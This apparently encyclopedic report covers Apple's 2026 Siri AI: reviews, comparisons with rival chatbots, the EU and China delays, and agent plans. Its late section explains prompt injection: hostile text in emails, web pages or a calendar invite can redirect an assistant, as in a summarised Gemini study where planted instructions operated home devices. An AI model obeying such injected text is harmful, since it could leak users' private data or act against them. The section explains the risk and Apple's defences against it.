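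John Voorhees of MacStories, quoted in *Siri AI Beta* (2026), thought Siri would suit people who use chatbots instead of Google Search. Siri gave decent but unadventurous suggestions for a day trip to Chicago, with links to sources, and follow-up questions improved them. He also found that some of Siri's knowledge was two to three weeks out of date, which could lead to wrong answers about recent changes, such as a restaurant that closed the week before.

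The same question could also get different answers. Siri offered Viticci a record from two years earlier when he typed a request for the latest single by the singer Phoebe Bridgers, but got the answer right when he asked aloud. Gizmodo found that some of Siri's facts came from websites its reviewer did not consider reputable.

Siri answered questions about pictures fairly well. When Viticci photographed a ship in an Italian harbour, Siri correctly identified it as the Palinuro, an Italian navy training vessel. In Engadget's tests, Siri identified a pen's brand and nib size but did not recognise a novelty cup from Ikea.

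### Actions in apps

Siri worked best with Apple's own apps, though not consistently. It could set several timers from one command, and Mayo used Calendar and Reminders more than before because adding events had become so easy. While looking at a place in Maps, he could tell Siri to put it in his calendar for the weekend.

Viticci's best example also came from Maps. While driving from Gaeta to Rome, he asked in a mix of English and Italian for a route with more motorway and fewer mountains. Siri suggested joining the motorway at Cassino and planned a route he called perfect.

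The failures he found were more basic. Siri showed an empty list when he asked for the notes in a folder, and told him a note containing a link had none. It left items out of his list of overdue tasks, apologised when he complained, and then did it again. Once it asked him to confirm that he wanted to copy a screenshot, then said it couldn't.

Siri was also weak at handling music. It could play a song, but Viticci could not get it to list the songs in a playlist. Voorhees found that Apple had given it little of the information that the Music app stores about each track. AppleScript, an older Apple tool for automating Macs, could access the same information, so the gap probably wasn't technically necessary.

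Mayo found that Siri could usually pick the right action from those that apps offer. For anything else, it could look at the screen but not tap the buttons. When Gizmodo's reviewer asked how much storage was left on the phone, for example, Siri gave directions to the right menu. In Engadget's test, Siri gave up on questions about settings.

Siri could fail even at actions it supported. Apple lists rotating a photo among the things Siri can do, but when Gizmodo's reviewer asked it to rotate one, Siri opened the crop tool and left the reviewer to make the change. The reviewer also asked Siri to find something their father would like and email their mother to suggest it for Father's Day. Siri picked a pair of AirPods and wrote the email but did not send it.

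Siri mostly couldn't work with other companies' apps until their developers added support. The notes app Drafts added it early, and Viticci used Siri to create a note in the app within seconds.

Stuff found that an early version of the Siri app did not save chats. A month later, Viticci saw delays when typing and source panels with no sources. Gizmodo's reviewer reported that the app deleted chats after 30 days by default, whereas Tom's Guide had found the setting for keeping chats on "Forever". Apple may have changed the default between betas, or one of the reports may be wrong.

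### Speech and speed

Reviewers disagreed about dictation, which had improved in Apple's own tests. Engadget found it much more accurate, especially with punctuation, and got better transcripts of long recordings with several speakers. Mayo thought dictation still felt "a bit behind", but added that Siri usually understood him even when the transcript was wrong. They may have used different phones, and only the newest models get Apple's better dictation.

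Android Authority tested Siri and Gemini in conversation by changing requests mid-sentence and jumping from the weather to historical trivia. Both assistants followed the changes. Siri's voice sounded more natural than Gemini's on the iPhone 17 Pro, but the improvement was smaller on an iPad Air that could not run Apple's larger on-device model.

None of these reviewers compared speakers with different accents, so their results give little idea of whether Siri understands someone from Glasgow or Mumbai as well as someone from California.

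Speed is also hard to judge because the reviewers gave impressions rather than systematic timings. Viticci estimated that identifying the ship took five seconds with Siri and would have taken 20 to 30 with ChatGPT. Much of that difference came from not having to open an app and upload a photo, so it is better evidence of convenience than of a faster model.

He also noticed that errors were more common when Siri took longer over a request. He suspected Apple's larger server model was responsible, but Siri didn't show which model it was using or how long it would take.

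### The same requests given to Gemini and ChatGPT

Some reviewers gave another chatbot the same task. The table shows the clearest results, all from the betas.

| Task | Siri AI | The other chatbot | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a restaurant recommendation and check its opening hours | Did both | Gemini did not find the message, but found the hours | Android Authority |
| Plan the day from the user's own data | Used details from several emails | Gemini found nothing in the connected inbox | Android Authority |
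| Describe an email on the screen | Good summary | Gemini's was similar but longer | Android Authority |
| Write an article in the reviewer's style | Too clinical | Gemini came closer | Android Authority |
| Make the reviewer look as if they were in Tokyo | Inconsistent, with an office block behind | Gemini produced a better likeness | Android Authority |
| Turn a car's PDF price sticker into an infographic | Could not do it | Gemini did it | Tom's Guide |
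| Order coffee and a doughnut through a delivery app | Could not do it | Gemini did it in just over two minutes | Tom's Guide |
| Find holiday dates in an old email | Did not find the right email | ChatGPT did it in a minute | MacStories |

Siri did well where it had better access to a reviewer's data, but it did worst with images and with tasks in other companies' apps. Tom's Guide's reviewer asked it to move a car in a photo to a beach, but it could not do that or make basic adjustments to the picture.

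Android Authority's reviewer acknowledged that the writing test was somewhat unfair to Siri, because Gemini could draw on years of the reviewer's work in Google's services. The ChatGPT result is more worrying for Apple, because ChatGPT was better at finding an old email, a task at which Siri is supposed to have the advantage.

Two other tests were more structured. In June, Grabham (2026) asked Siri and Gemini the same ten questions and gave his opinion of each response in *I asked Apple's new Siri AI and Google Gemini*. Stuff's *I asked Apple’s new Siri AI and ChatGPT the same 10 questions* compared Siri with ChatGPT in the same way. Ten questions are too few to estimate an error rate, and a reader can't easily separate the quality of the answers from one writer's taste.

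TechRadar's *I compared Siri AI to Gemini on Android* describes a longer but still informal trial, in which the reviewer spent six weeks on a Mac, often giving both assistants the same prompt. Claude featured even less in these comparisons, though Viticci found Siri more flexible than Claude with Apple's Reminders app because Claude had to use an older, more limited connection.

### The September release

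Apple released Siri AI with iOS 27 on 14 September, in English, with a beta label and a waitlist. Apple called it "a profoundly more capable and personal assistant" in its headline that day.

Reviewers who had spent the summer with the betas published their reviews the same day. After three months of use, Viticci (2026) called the results "hit or miss" in *iOS and iPadOS 27*. He had no doubt that Siri was better than before at its ordinary tasks, and he preferred it to anything else for working with Apple's own apps. But he thought it could not compete on intelligence with models from the four leading American AI companies.

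Moren (2026), in *iOS 27 Review*, was more enthusiastic. While driving, he asked Siri for an old episode of a history podcast about the American Revolution, without knowing the episode's title. Siri found it after a short wait and played it. His request was easier than the podcast request that had been unreliable in February's tests, because he named the podcast.

Moren's wife had texted him about a pool party, and Siri also told him the date and who would be there. It identified one guest with an ambiguous name from the partner's name next to it. Moren warned that Siri could misunderstand requests and make things up, as other chatbots do. He thought the biggest challenge might be persuading people who had given up on Siri to ask it for anything more than a timer.

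### After the release

Reviewers have tested the finished software much less. TechRadar's *I finally got Siri AI on my iPhone* describes using Siri for five tasks normally given to ChatGPT's voice mode, after the reviewer got access on 17 September. The headline added "I wasn't expecting it to be this good", but this was a first impression after about a day.

By 8 November, Persaud had used Siri for much longer (*4 Of The Biggest Problems I Have With Siri AI*, 2026). It found the dates and location of an upcoming holiday in her email within seconds. When she asked about transport from the airport with the booking on the screen, Siri found a friend's group-chat message confirming that the transfer was free, then opened a new message so that she could check the transfer was booked.

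This is good evidence that personal context and onscreen awareness work together in the released product. Most of her complaints were about getting Siri to respond. Sometimes it heard a question and didn't answer. It often answered on her iPhone when she was speaking to her Apple Watch, and the watch sometimes didn't respond even with no iPhone nearby. She found Gemini better at choosing whether to answer on a Google phone or watch.

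In early November, *Apple's new CEO sees early wins, but the honeymoon is over* (Herrera, 2026) described the reviews as mixed and put Siri AI well behind the leading chatbots from OpenAI and Anthropic. Reviewers largely agree that it is far better than the old Siri, but few would call it equal to those chatbots. Some still prefer it for quick questions because it is always within reach.

By early December, no one outside Apple appears to have tested the released version's accuracy on a fixed set of questions and published the scores. So there is no public figure to compare with the one-third failure rate that Gurman reported for the version Apple abandoned.

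### How many people use it

At its iPhone event on 9 September, Apple said people made more than 2.5 billion Siri requests a day, according to PhoneArena. This is Apple's best-known usage figure, and it covers Siri as a whole. Nearly all those requests must have gone to the old Siri, because the release was still five days away.

AppleInsider's *Over 2.5 billion daily Siri requests put Apple's AI overhaul in perspective* (2026) reported that the number came up again with Apple's results in November. Apple also had more than 2.5 billion active devices by then, so this was roughly one request per device per day. Since the request figure had not visibly changed, it can't show whether Siri AI has led people to use Siri more.

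Apple's sales are no better as a guide. The results from Cook's last earnings call, on 30 July (Snell, 2026, *One last time, this is Tim*), covered a quarter that ended on 27 June, when only developers had the beta. iPhone sales set a record for the season in the next quarter, but Siri AI was available for only about the last two weeks of it.

Apple's accounts show that running the assistant costs it money. On 2 November, Apple forecast a gross margin, the share of sales left after direct costs, of 45 to 46 per cent for the final quarter of the year, down from 47.9 per cent. According to Herrera, it blamed the price of memory chips and, in part, the expansion of Siri AI. Rijo (2026) noted in *Apple's AI research lifts its quarterly costs by up to 13%* that the server costs now count against Apple's services business. These costs will presumably grow as more people get access, but Apple does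 not appear to have published a separate number of Siri AI users.

### Five more languages

On 26 October, Apple made Siri AI available in more languages, six weeks after the English release. It had promised French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish at the September event, according to Engadget's *Siri AI will be available in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish*.

Viticci's half-Italian request in July suggests that the underlying models could already understand some languages that Apple did not yet support. Official support also requires things like reliable speech recognition and a suitable voice. The detailed tests were almost all in English, so they are a poor guide to how well Siri AI works for people who began using it in other languages, such as Korean, in October.

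## The delay in the European Union and China

On 8 June, the day it introduced Siri AI, Apple announced that it would leave the assistant out of iOS 27 and iPadOS 27 throughout the EU. It blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that requires very large platforms to open certain functions to competitors. The European Commission, which enforces the law, replied that the decision was Apple's own. Apple added French, Portuguese and Spanish, among other languages, in October, but people in France, Portugal and Spain still could not use Siri AI on an iPhone.

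Europeans can use Siri AI on Macs and the Vision Pro headset. They can't use it on an Apple Watch because the watch needs a paired iPhone that has Siri AI, according to Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026).

Developers in the EU can't test Siri AI in their iPhone apps either, even if their customers live elsewhere. One developer asked Apple for a workaround in a thread on its developer forum, *Supported end-to-end testing route for EU-based developers targeting Siri AI*. Developers could use simulators to check parts of the code, but not how Siri would work on a real phone.

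### What the DMA requires of Apple

The DMA applies only to the services that the Commission has listed for each company it designates as a gatekeeper. For Apple, these are the App Store, Safari, iOS and iPadOS. The Commission listed iOS in September 2023 and iPadOS in April 2024, according to Apfelpatient.

The Mac's operating system, macOS, is not on the list. The main test is how many people and businesses in the EU use a service, and far fewer people use Macs than iPhones. The Commission has listed a computer operating system, Microsoft's Windows.

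The dispute over Siri AI concerns Article 6(7), which requires a gatekeeper that controls an operating system to let other companies use the same hardware and software features as its own services, free of charge. The European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* adds that the user must consent, and that the gatekeeper may take "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to protect the integrity of its system if it can justify them.

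Suppose someone in Berlin asks ChatGPT instead of Siri when their mother's flight lands. Equal treatment would presumably mean that, with the user's permission, ChatGPT could search their email and use app actions as Siri can, such as adding the landing time to the calendar.

The Commission has not published a list of the features Apple would have to open to competing assistants, but its plans for Google's Android are a good indication. In January 2026 it began to specify how Google must share the Android features that Gemini uses. Under its April draft, a competing assistant could send an email through the user's preferred app, order food or share a photo with friends. Apple advertises similar abilities for Siri AI.

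Apple objected to that draft as well. In May it warned that opening Android in this way would pose serious risks to privacy, security and safety, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27 Features You Can't Use in the EU* (2026). Although Android is a competitor's system, Apple had an interest in the outcome because the Commission could ask for the same on the iPhone.

### Apple's case

Apple argued in June that, under regulators' reading of the DMA, releasing Siri AI in the EU would immediately require it to give any AI system "nearly unlimited access to a user's device". Another company's assistant could then read and send messages, buy things, open files and act in any app without the user's supervision. Apple added that security researchers had already hijacked AI systems to steal passwords and photos.

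An assistant that reads email can treat a stranger's text as instructions, so a scam message might cause it to forward the user's bank letters. Siri AI has the same risk, but Apple controls its safeguards, such as asking for confirmation before some actions. Apple also can't extend the protections of Private Cloud Compute to text that ChatGPT sends to OpenAI's servers.

Apple proposed the Trusted System Agent, software that would sit between other companies' assistants and the phone and give those assistants access to the same features as Siri AI. Apple offered to release Siri AI in the EU and introduce the agent gradually over 18 months. It said the Commission had rejected this and all its other proposals.

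According to Politis' *Apple-EU Clash Deepens Over New AI-Powered Siri*, which summarises a Financial Times report, Apple had proposed the agent in November 2025 but had not built it, and wanted the Commission's approval before starting. A Commission official said that Apple had not presented a detailed plan beyond the basic concept and seemed mainly interested in permission to comply later.

### The Commission's reply

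Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters on 9 June that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Apple failed to make its AI tool to comply to EU regulations* (2026). He said Apple had been unable to develop a solution that met the EU's privacy and security standards. Il Sole 24 Ore reported that Apple had instead asked for an exemption of at least 18 months, which Regnier said was "not an option".

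The Commission says in its Q&A that such an exemption would be illegal and that it could have strengthened Apple's position in a market that is still developing.

The European consumer organisation BEUC took the Commission's side, calling consumer protection a "pretext" and arguing that 18 months of privileged access would give Siri a head start over its competitors. BEUC's point holds for tasks that need the phone's data and apps, because OpenAI can't make up for missing access to a user's email by building a better model. In general, though, Siri is hardly ahead of ChatGPT.

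BEUC also pointed out that Apple had blamed the DMA when it withheld Live Translation, an AirPods feature, from the EU, then released it there a few months later. This is a good reason not to assume that features Apple withholds will stay unavailable. It is a weaker guide to how long Siri AI will take, because giving other companies safe access to email and app controls is probably a much bigger job.

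### Whether the law forced the delay

As the Commission says, the DMA does not ban Siri AI, but Apple could not legally have released it in September without giving competitors equivalent access, and it had not built the software to do that. Releasing it anyway would have risked a fine of up to 10 per cent of Apple's worldwide annual turnover, which would be more than $40 billion based on its 2025 sales of about $416 billion. By comparison, the Commission fined Apple €500 million in April 2025 over its App Store rules.

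Apple still had a good deal of control over the timing. It had known since 2023 that the DMA covered iOS, and it first announced the most sensitive Siri features in 2024. If Apple had started building the agent when it proposed the idea in November 2025, an 18-month project would have finished around May 2027. Under Apple's plan, competitors would not have had full access until about March 2028, 18 months after the September release.

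Apple was understandably reluctant to build a security system before it had approval, since the Commission might have rejected it. But the Commission could hardly approve such a system from a basic concept. Both sides' accounts of the talks can therefore be true. Apple did make proposals, and the Commission may well have received nothing detailed enough to approve.

Apple's claim about "nearly unlimited access" is harder to accept, because the Commission's published guidance allows for consent and security measures. But the guidance's security exception protects the integrity of the operating system and devices, so it is unclear whether Apple could refuse an assistant because its maker would keep people's emails for years. The Commission may think consent and EU privacy law are enough to deal with that, but Apple clearly does not.

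Apple and the Commission have had a similar argument over notifications. In a submission to the German parliament's lobbying register, Apple complained that the Commission had forced it to let companies collect the full content of people's iPhone notifications. The Commission describes its rules as letting iPhone owners read and answer notifications on another company's smartwatch. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a watch has to receive a message to show it, so the important question is what the watch's maker may do with the message afterwards.

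The Mac release helps explain why Apple withheld the iPhone version. Apfelpatient argued that DMA designation alone explained which devices got Siri AI. This supports Apple's claim that it acted because of the law and had no general objection to offering Siri AI in Europe. But the Mac release also weakens the security argument a little, because Mac owners have long been able to let other companies' apps read the screen and control other programs.

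Google has handled the same rule differently, keeping Gemini on Android phones in the EU while the Commission works out what access competitors should get. The procedure is meant to take six months, and the final decision carries no fine. Google's position was easier in one way, because Gemini was already available when the proceedings began. Its example still suggests that Apple had alternatives to an indefinite delay, though with more legal risk.

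Apple wanted to release Siri AI first and give competitors access later, but the DMA ruled this out. Apple then chose to withhold the assistant, and it prolonged the wait by deciding not to build the agent without approval.

### From Cook's call to December

Tim Cook, who was still Apple's chief executive, discussed the dispute with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, in a video call on 30 June. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks* that Siri AI remained blocked after the call. The Commission called it "a constructive exchange on topics of common interest" and said work was continuing, according to The Standard's *EU says it held constructive talks with Apple CEO Cook*.

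The Financial Times reported that the main subject was how Apple could release Siri AI without risking penalties. When the newspaper asked the White House about the dispute, an official pointed to a February 2025 memorandum in which President Trump told officials to consider tariffs in response to unfair foreign fines. The Commission says it does not link DMA enforcement to trade policy.

The talks produced no timetable over the summer. On 18 August, Apple still had no clear date for bringing the new assistant to iPhones and iPads in the EU, according to *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026). iOS 27 came out there in September without it.

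On 4 October, Gurman wrote that the delay would last about five more months at best (van Genabith, 2026, *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa*). That would mean March 2027 at the earliest.

Gurman also suspected that Apple was using the delay as leverage, hoping frustrated customers would pressure the Commission. Van Genabith pointed out that this was Gurman's opinion and that Apple had not confirmed any such strategy. Hart had similarly written in June, in *Apple wants Europe to blink*, that Apple wanted iPhone owners to blame the EU.

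Apple put the DMA in the headline of its June statement, and the delay drew public attention to the law. Markeviciute (2026), in *The EU's Digital Markets Act*, wrote that the delay had turned the DMA from "a Brussels bubble debate into a consumer issue". But the delay also hurts Apple, because it can't use Siri AI to sell iPhones in a market of 450 million people. Apple may be using the delay as leverage and also have real concerns about security.

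By early December, neither side appeared to have announced an agreement or a release date. Competitors also still lacked the access they would get when Siri AI launched in the EU, because Apple does not have to share those features until it offers them there.

### Why China is a different problem

Apple also left China out of the release, as MacRumors' *New Siri AI Features Won't Be Available in EU Later This Year* (2026) reported in June. The restriction in China covers Macs as well. The EU's main concern is competition, whereas China controls which generative AI services companies may offer to the public and what those services may produce.

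Chinese rules that took effect in August 2023 require providers to keep their services from generating content that the state prohibits. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must also complete a security assessment and register its algorithms with the authorities. A general assistant that answers questions about the news would almost certainly need approval from the main regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China.

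Google's involvement makes approval harder. China has blocked most of Google's services for years, and Google does not offer Gemini there. Apple refined several of its models with Gemini's help, and the largest runs in Google's data centres, none of which are in mainland China. Chinese law also restricts sending personal data abroad. Apple already stores Chinese customers' iCloud data inside the country with a local partner, and it would probably need a similar arrangement for Siri's servers.

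The best-known local partner is Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, said in February 2025 that Apple had chosen Alibaba's AI for iPhones in China. Press reports have also named Baidu, the Chinese search company. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that the regulator was holding up Apple and Alibaba's applications because of trade tensions with the United States.

Those reports concerned earlier Apple Intelligence features and came before the agreement with Google, so they don't establish who would supply Siri AI. Apple could perhaps use Alibaba's models in place of its own, if the new Siri lets it swap models as Gurman reported. It would then have to make personal context and app actions work reliably with another company's model. Apple has confirmed that China would not get Siri AI at launch but does not appear to have announced a release date or a local supplier.

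## Siri as an agent and Apple's plans for 2027

In May, Gurman called the rebuilt Siri an "always-on agent" as well as a chatbot, and Gizmodo's *Siri’s Total Chatbot Makeover Is Imminent With iOS 27* described this as the biggest change in his report. The Siri AI that Apple released in September can take several steps to handle one request, but it waits for each request and stops once it has done what it can, so it isn't always on.

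If a user asks when Mom's flight lands, Siri AI can look for the answer. An always-on agent could take a standing instruction, such as "Make sure somebody meets Mom at the airport". It would track the flight all day and, if the flight were delayed by two hours, check who was free later and suggest a new plan without another prompt.

### A packing list and a coffee order

In one of Apple's June demonstrations, Siri AI took camping recommendations from an email and added them to a packing list in Notes, according to Axios. It had to find the email, pick out the useful items and change the note. The task suits Siri AI because Apple makes both apps, so it could give Siri an action for every step. A mistake would also be easy to fix, since the user can delete a line from the list.

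Reviewers have had Siri act in apps including Mail, Messages, Calendar, Reminders, Maps and Music, but usually in only one or two at a time. In one of the longest tests, Android Authority's restaurant test in June, Siri used Messages, the web and Calendar, but the reviewer still had to ask for the reply and the lunch appointment.

Ordering a meal is harder. In the summer test by Tom's Guide, Gemini ordered a coffee and a doughnut through a delivery app, but Siri could not. An order involves choosing a shop, an item, a size, an address and a way to pay. Siri relies on app intents to act inside other companies' apps, as Cult of Mac noted in June, so the delivery company would have to supply intents for each step. Gemini can work through an app's screens much as a person would, so it depends less on the delivery company.

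In July, 9to5Mac reported that the third developer beta of iOS 27 let Siri read data from other companies' apps, but the only examples anyone had found were battery levels in apps for electric cars. Siri could read them from Ford's app and from Tessie, an unofficial app for Teslas, but apparently not from Tesla's own app. It asked for permission before reading the data.

Siri also seems to stop before contacting other people. It left Gizmodo's Father's Day email unsent, and the released version opened the message about Persaud's airport transfer for her to check. Both cases fit Apple's rule on confirming serious actions, but they don't show exactly when Siri will ask for confirmation.

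### New actions in the iOS 27.3 beta

Apple is testing many more Siri actions in iOS 27.3, and sent the third beta to developers on 30 November. MacDailyNews' *What’s new in Apple’s third betas of iOS 27.3 and iPadOS 27.3* (2026) lists additions in 14 of Apple's apps, including Mail, Messages, Photos and Safari. In the beta, Siri can unsubscribe from mailing lists, schedule or unsend messages, organise files, make playlists and manage Safari's tabs and history.

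Siri can also use Health data if the user allows it, and it controls smart home devices better. A feature called Ask About Page lets Siri read a whole web page in Safari, including parts not on the screen.

Most of these actions are minor alone but more useful in combination. For example, an assistant that can search email and organise files should be able to collect the documents for a trip in one folder. Several of the actions are also easy to reverse, which makes them a sensible place to start.

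The third beta adds a set of templates that other companies can use in their video apps. Apple is expanding Siri's abilities this way, one category of app at a time. Siri will be able to order coffee only when Apple has a suitable template and the delivery company supports it.

Apple has said that iOS 27.3 will come out in December. Gizchina's *iOS 27.3 Is Almost Here, and iPhone Duo Owners Win Big* (2026) predicts a release between 11 and 14 December, based on the dates of similar updates in the previous three years. Until then, all these features are in test software, and Apple could still withdraw some of them. It tested the redesigned Health app for iOS 27.2, pulled it, and then brought it back for iOS 27.3.

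### Ternus's meeting with Federighi

Most of the news about 2027 comes from Gurman's newsletter of 8 November. Gurman reported that John Ternus, Apple's new chief executive, had recently met Craig Federighi in private and pressed him to speed up the company's software plans. Ternus wanted Apple to move "beyond merely making necessary improvements to Siri" (Gurman, quoted in Reece, 2026) and was frustrated by what he saw as a reluctance to embrace AI as urgently as Apple's competitors had.

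Federighi comes across in the newsletter as a sceptic. According to Rechsteiner (2026), in *Bericht*, Gurman wrote that Federighi worried about privacy, security, jobs and AI's wider effects on society. He also planned 12 to 18 months ahead, while Apple's hardware teams planned several years ahead. When people disagreed with him, he would often keep arguing until they gave up.

The account of the meeting fits some of what Federighi has said in public. In June he told reporters that it was "very early days" for agents that do long tasks, but added that everyone was now building on agentic designs. His caution has not stopped Apple from releasing Siri AI, an assistant that reads people's email, and he led the project that finally delivered it. The account comes from unnamed people, and some of the employees behind it may have lost arguments with him.

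Quintet (2026), in *Apple’s New CEO Isn’t Satisfied With Siri’s AI Progress*, gives the timetable from the same newsletter:

- Wider control of Apple's own apps could arrive as early as December 2026.
- Deeper control of other companies' apps may follow in spring 2027.
- Siri could start to become a more independent agent in 2027, continuing with a task without a command for each step.

AppleInsider's *Siri AI won't get more control of Apple apps until Spring 2027* (2026) gives a later date for the first item. December seems more likely, because the new actions are already in the betas and Apple has promised the update for that month. Spring looks more likely for other companies' apps, because their developers have to do some of the work.

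The third item is much less certain. Gurman said he had been told that Apple eventually wanted Siri to pursue goals by itself. He believed the change could begin as early as 2027, but he did not know how it would work and did not report that Apple had set a date.

Apple's own job listings provide some evidence for the plan that doesn't depend on Gurman's sources. On 20 November, Pandey (2026) reported in *Apple wants to turn Siri into your personal AI agent* that Apple had posted new listings for work on a personal agent that could complete complex tasks for its user. The listings are good evidence that Apple wants to build such an agent but weak evidence of a release in 2027, since a company that is still hiring for a project may be years from finishing it.

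Gurman reported that Mike Rockwell, who runs Siri and led its rebuild, was considering leaving his job or the company in 2027, when the harder work on agents would be under way.

### Dots, Muse and Grok

Gurman compared Siri with OpenAI's Dots, Meta's Muse and Elon Musk's Grok. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *苹果AI计划曝光* (2026), he wrote that these products could keep track of a goal, decide what to do next and carry on without an instruction for each step. With Siri AI, the user has to keep track of the goal and decide what to do next.

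Meta launched its Muse agent in Canada in September. In early November it introduced "spaces", where users describe a tool they want and Muse builds it inside the app. Quintet called Siri "woefully underpowered" compared with Muse and Grok Bot and found it hard to see Apple catching up.

That is a fair judgement of what the products are designed to do, but it is little guide to how reliably they do it. Even an agent that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time will fail about a third of 20-step tasks. If it works unattended, the user may not discover a mistake until it has caused a problem, such as their mother being left waiting at the airport.

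Siri can also read a person's messages on an iPhone, an advantage the others can't easily match because Apple decides which apps get that access. Someone who wants Muse to act on a friend's text may have to copy it into Muse.

### Instructions hidden in messages and web pages

Siri's access to messages also creates its main safety problem. A language model receives the user's request, Apple's instructions and the email Siri has just found as one stream of text. Nothing in that text reliably separates commands from material the model should only read. If a stranger's email contains an instruction to Siri, the model may follow it, which security researchers call prompt injection.

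When a user asks about Mom's flight, Siri searches the inbox and could find a scam message about flights alongside her real one. It would then read both, even if the user never opened the scam message.

The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, argued in 2025 that an assistant is especially dangerous when it can access private data, read text from strangers and send information out. Siri AI can do all three, since it can search years of messages, read email from anyone who knows the user's address and write emails. A chatbot without access to the user's data might give a bad answer after reading a hostile web page, but it can't forward the user's bank letters.

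*Invitation Is All You Need* (2025), by Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair, showed that the danger is real in a similar assistant, Google's Gemini. The researchers hid instructions in a Google Calendar invitation. When the calendar's owner asked Gemini about the week's events, it read the instructions and could follow them to operate devices in the owner's home, such as the boiler and the window shutters. The researchers told Google before they published, and Google added defences.

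Siri AI has different safeguards, so the same attack might not work on an iPhone. But Siri also reads calendars and controls smart homes, and iOS 27.3 will improve that control.

Ask About Page could add to the risk because it lets Siri read the whole page, including paragraphs the user never scrolled to, and one of those could contain a hostile instruction. When Siri reads only what is on the screen, the user can see most of the same text.

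### Apple's safeguards

Apple has several protections that limit what an injected instruction could do, although it built some of them for other reasons.

| Safeguard | What it helps to prevent | What it doesn't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation before serious actions | Siri cancelling or sending something the user didn't ask for | Harm when the user approves without reading, or when Siri gives a false answer |
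| A fixed set of actions | Siri pressing any button in any app | Misuse of the actions in the set |
| Permission to read another company's app | Siri reading apps the user hasn't approved | Misuse of data from approved apps |
| Face ID, Touch ID or a passcode for locked content | Somebody else using Siri to see it | An attack that arrives while the owner is using the phone |
| Private Cloud Compute | Apple or Google reading the request | Instructions hidden in the text of the request |

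Confirmation is probably the most important of these against theft, because a person has to approve an action prompted by hostile text before Siri carries it out. It works less well the more often Siri asks, since someone who has approved 50 harmless requests in a week may not read the next one closely. It also doesn't help if the attacker only wants Siri to give a wrong answer, such as a fraudster's phone number in place of the airline's.

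Restricting Siri to a fixed set of actions keeps it out of many apps, but it also limits what an attacker who takes control of Siri can do, a benefit its critics underrate. An attacker who controls an agent with no such restriction can press any button the agent can, including those that spend money.

Every new action Siri can take weakens this protection a little. An injected instruction to reorganise a playlist would be a nuisance, but one to delete files or send a message could do lasting harm. Apple therefore has good reason to base its confirmation requests on how easily the user can undo an action.

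A safeguard in the iOS 27.3 betas also failed without an attack. Apps can mark content as locked, so that the phone should ask for Face ID, Touch ID or a passcode before showing it. In the second beta, according to Gizchina, Siri could reveal this content without that check if asked the right question. Apple listed the fault as a known issue and marked it as fixed in the third beta.

This was a fault in Siri's access checks and did not involve prompt injection. Someone who picked up another person's phone could have exploited it. But it shows that when Siri gets a new route to an app's data, the app's existing protections must also cover that route, and Apple is now adding new routes in 14 apps at once.

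### Costly delay or reasonable caution

Those who think Apple is too slow worry that people will settle on another company's agent. Somebody who has spent a year teaching Muse how they like to travel has a reason to keep using it, even if Siri later becomes as good. In *Apple's AI agent may arrive too late as rivals race ahead*, Chawake (2026) blamed Apple's slow release cycle, which could leave Siri behind agents that are updated more quickly. Gurman also reported that Apple was changing how it develops iOS 28, which may be an attempt to address this.

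In June, Ray Wang, an analyst at Constellation Research, told Axios that Apple had probably done the right thing for consumers by concentrating on privacy, security and trust, and that "if it takes them longer to get there, it doesn't matter". He said software developers were an exception because they see how fast AI is moving elsewhere and want Apple to keep up. Five months later, Gurman reported that Apple's chief executive was impatient.

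Reece agreed with Apple's critics that the company had not caught up, but thought the Gemini deal would help it leap forward in 2027 as Gemini improved. Better models would make Siri's plans more reliable, but Siri would still need permission to use a delivery app and rules for when to ask before paying.

Caution is a good reason to keep Siri from spending money or writing to people unsupervised. But Apple missed its earlier dates because the software didn't work, so caution is a poor explanation for most of the present gap.

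Ternus and Federighi could both be right about different actions. Apple can quickly add actions for playlists, tabs and file folders, because mistakes there are easy to fix. Before it lets an agent book a taxi for a user's mother while the user is asleep, Apple needs much stronger evidence that the agent will book the right one and that text in someone else's email can't change where the car goes.
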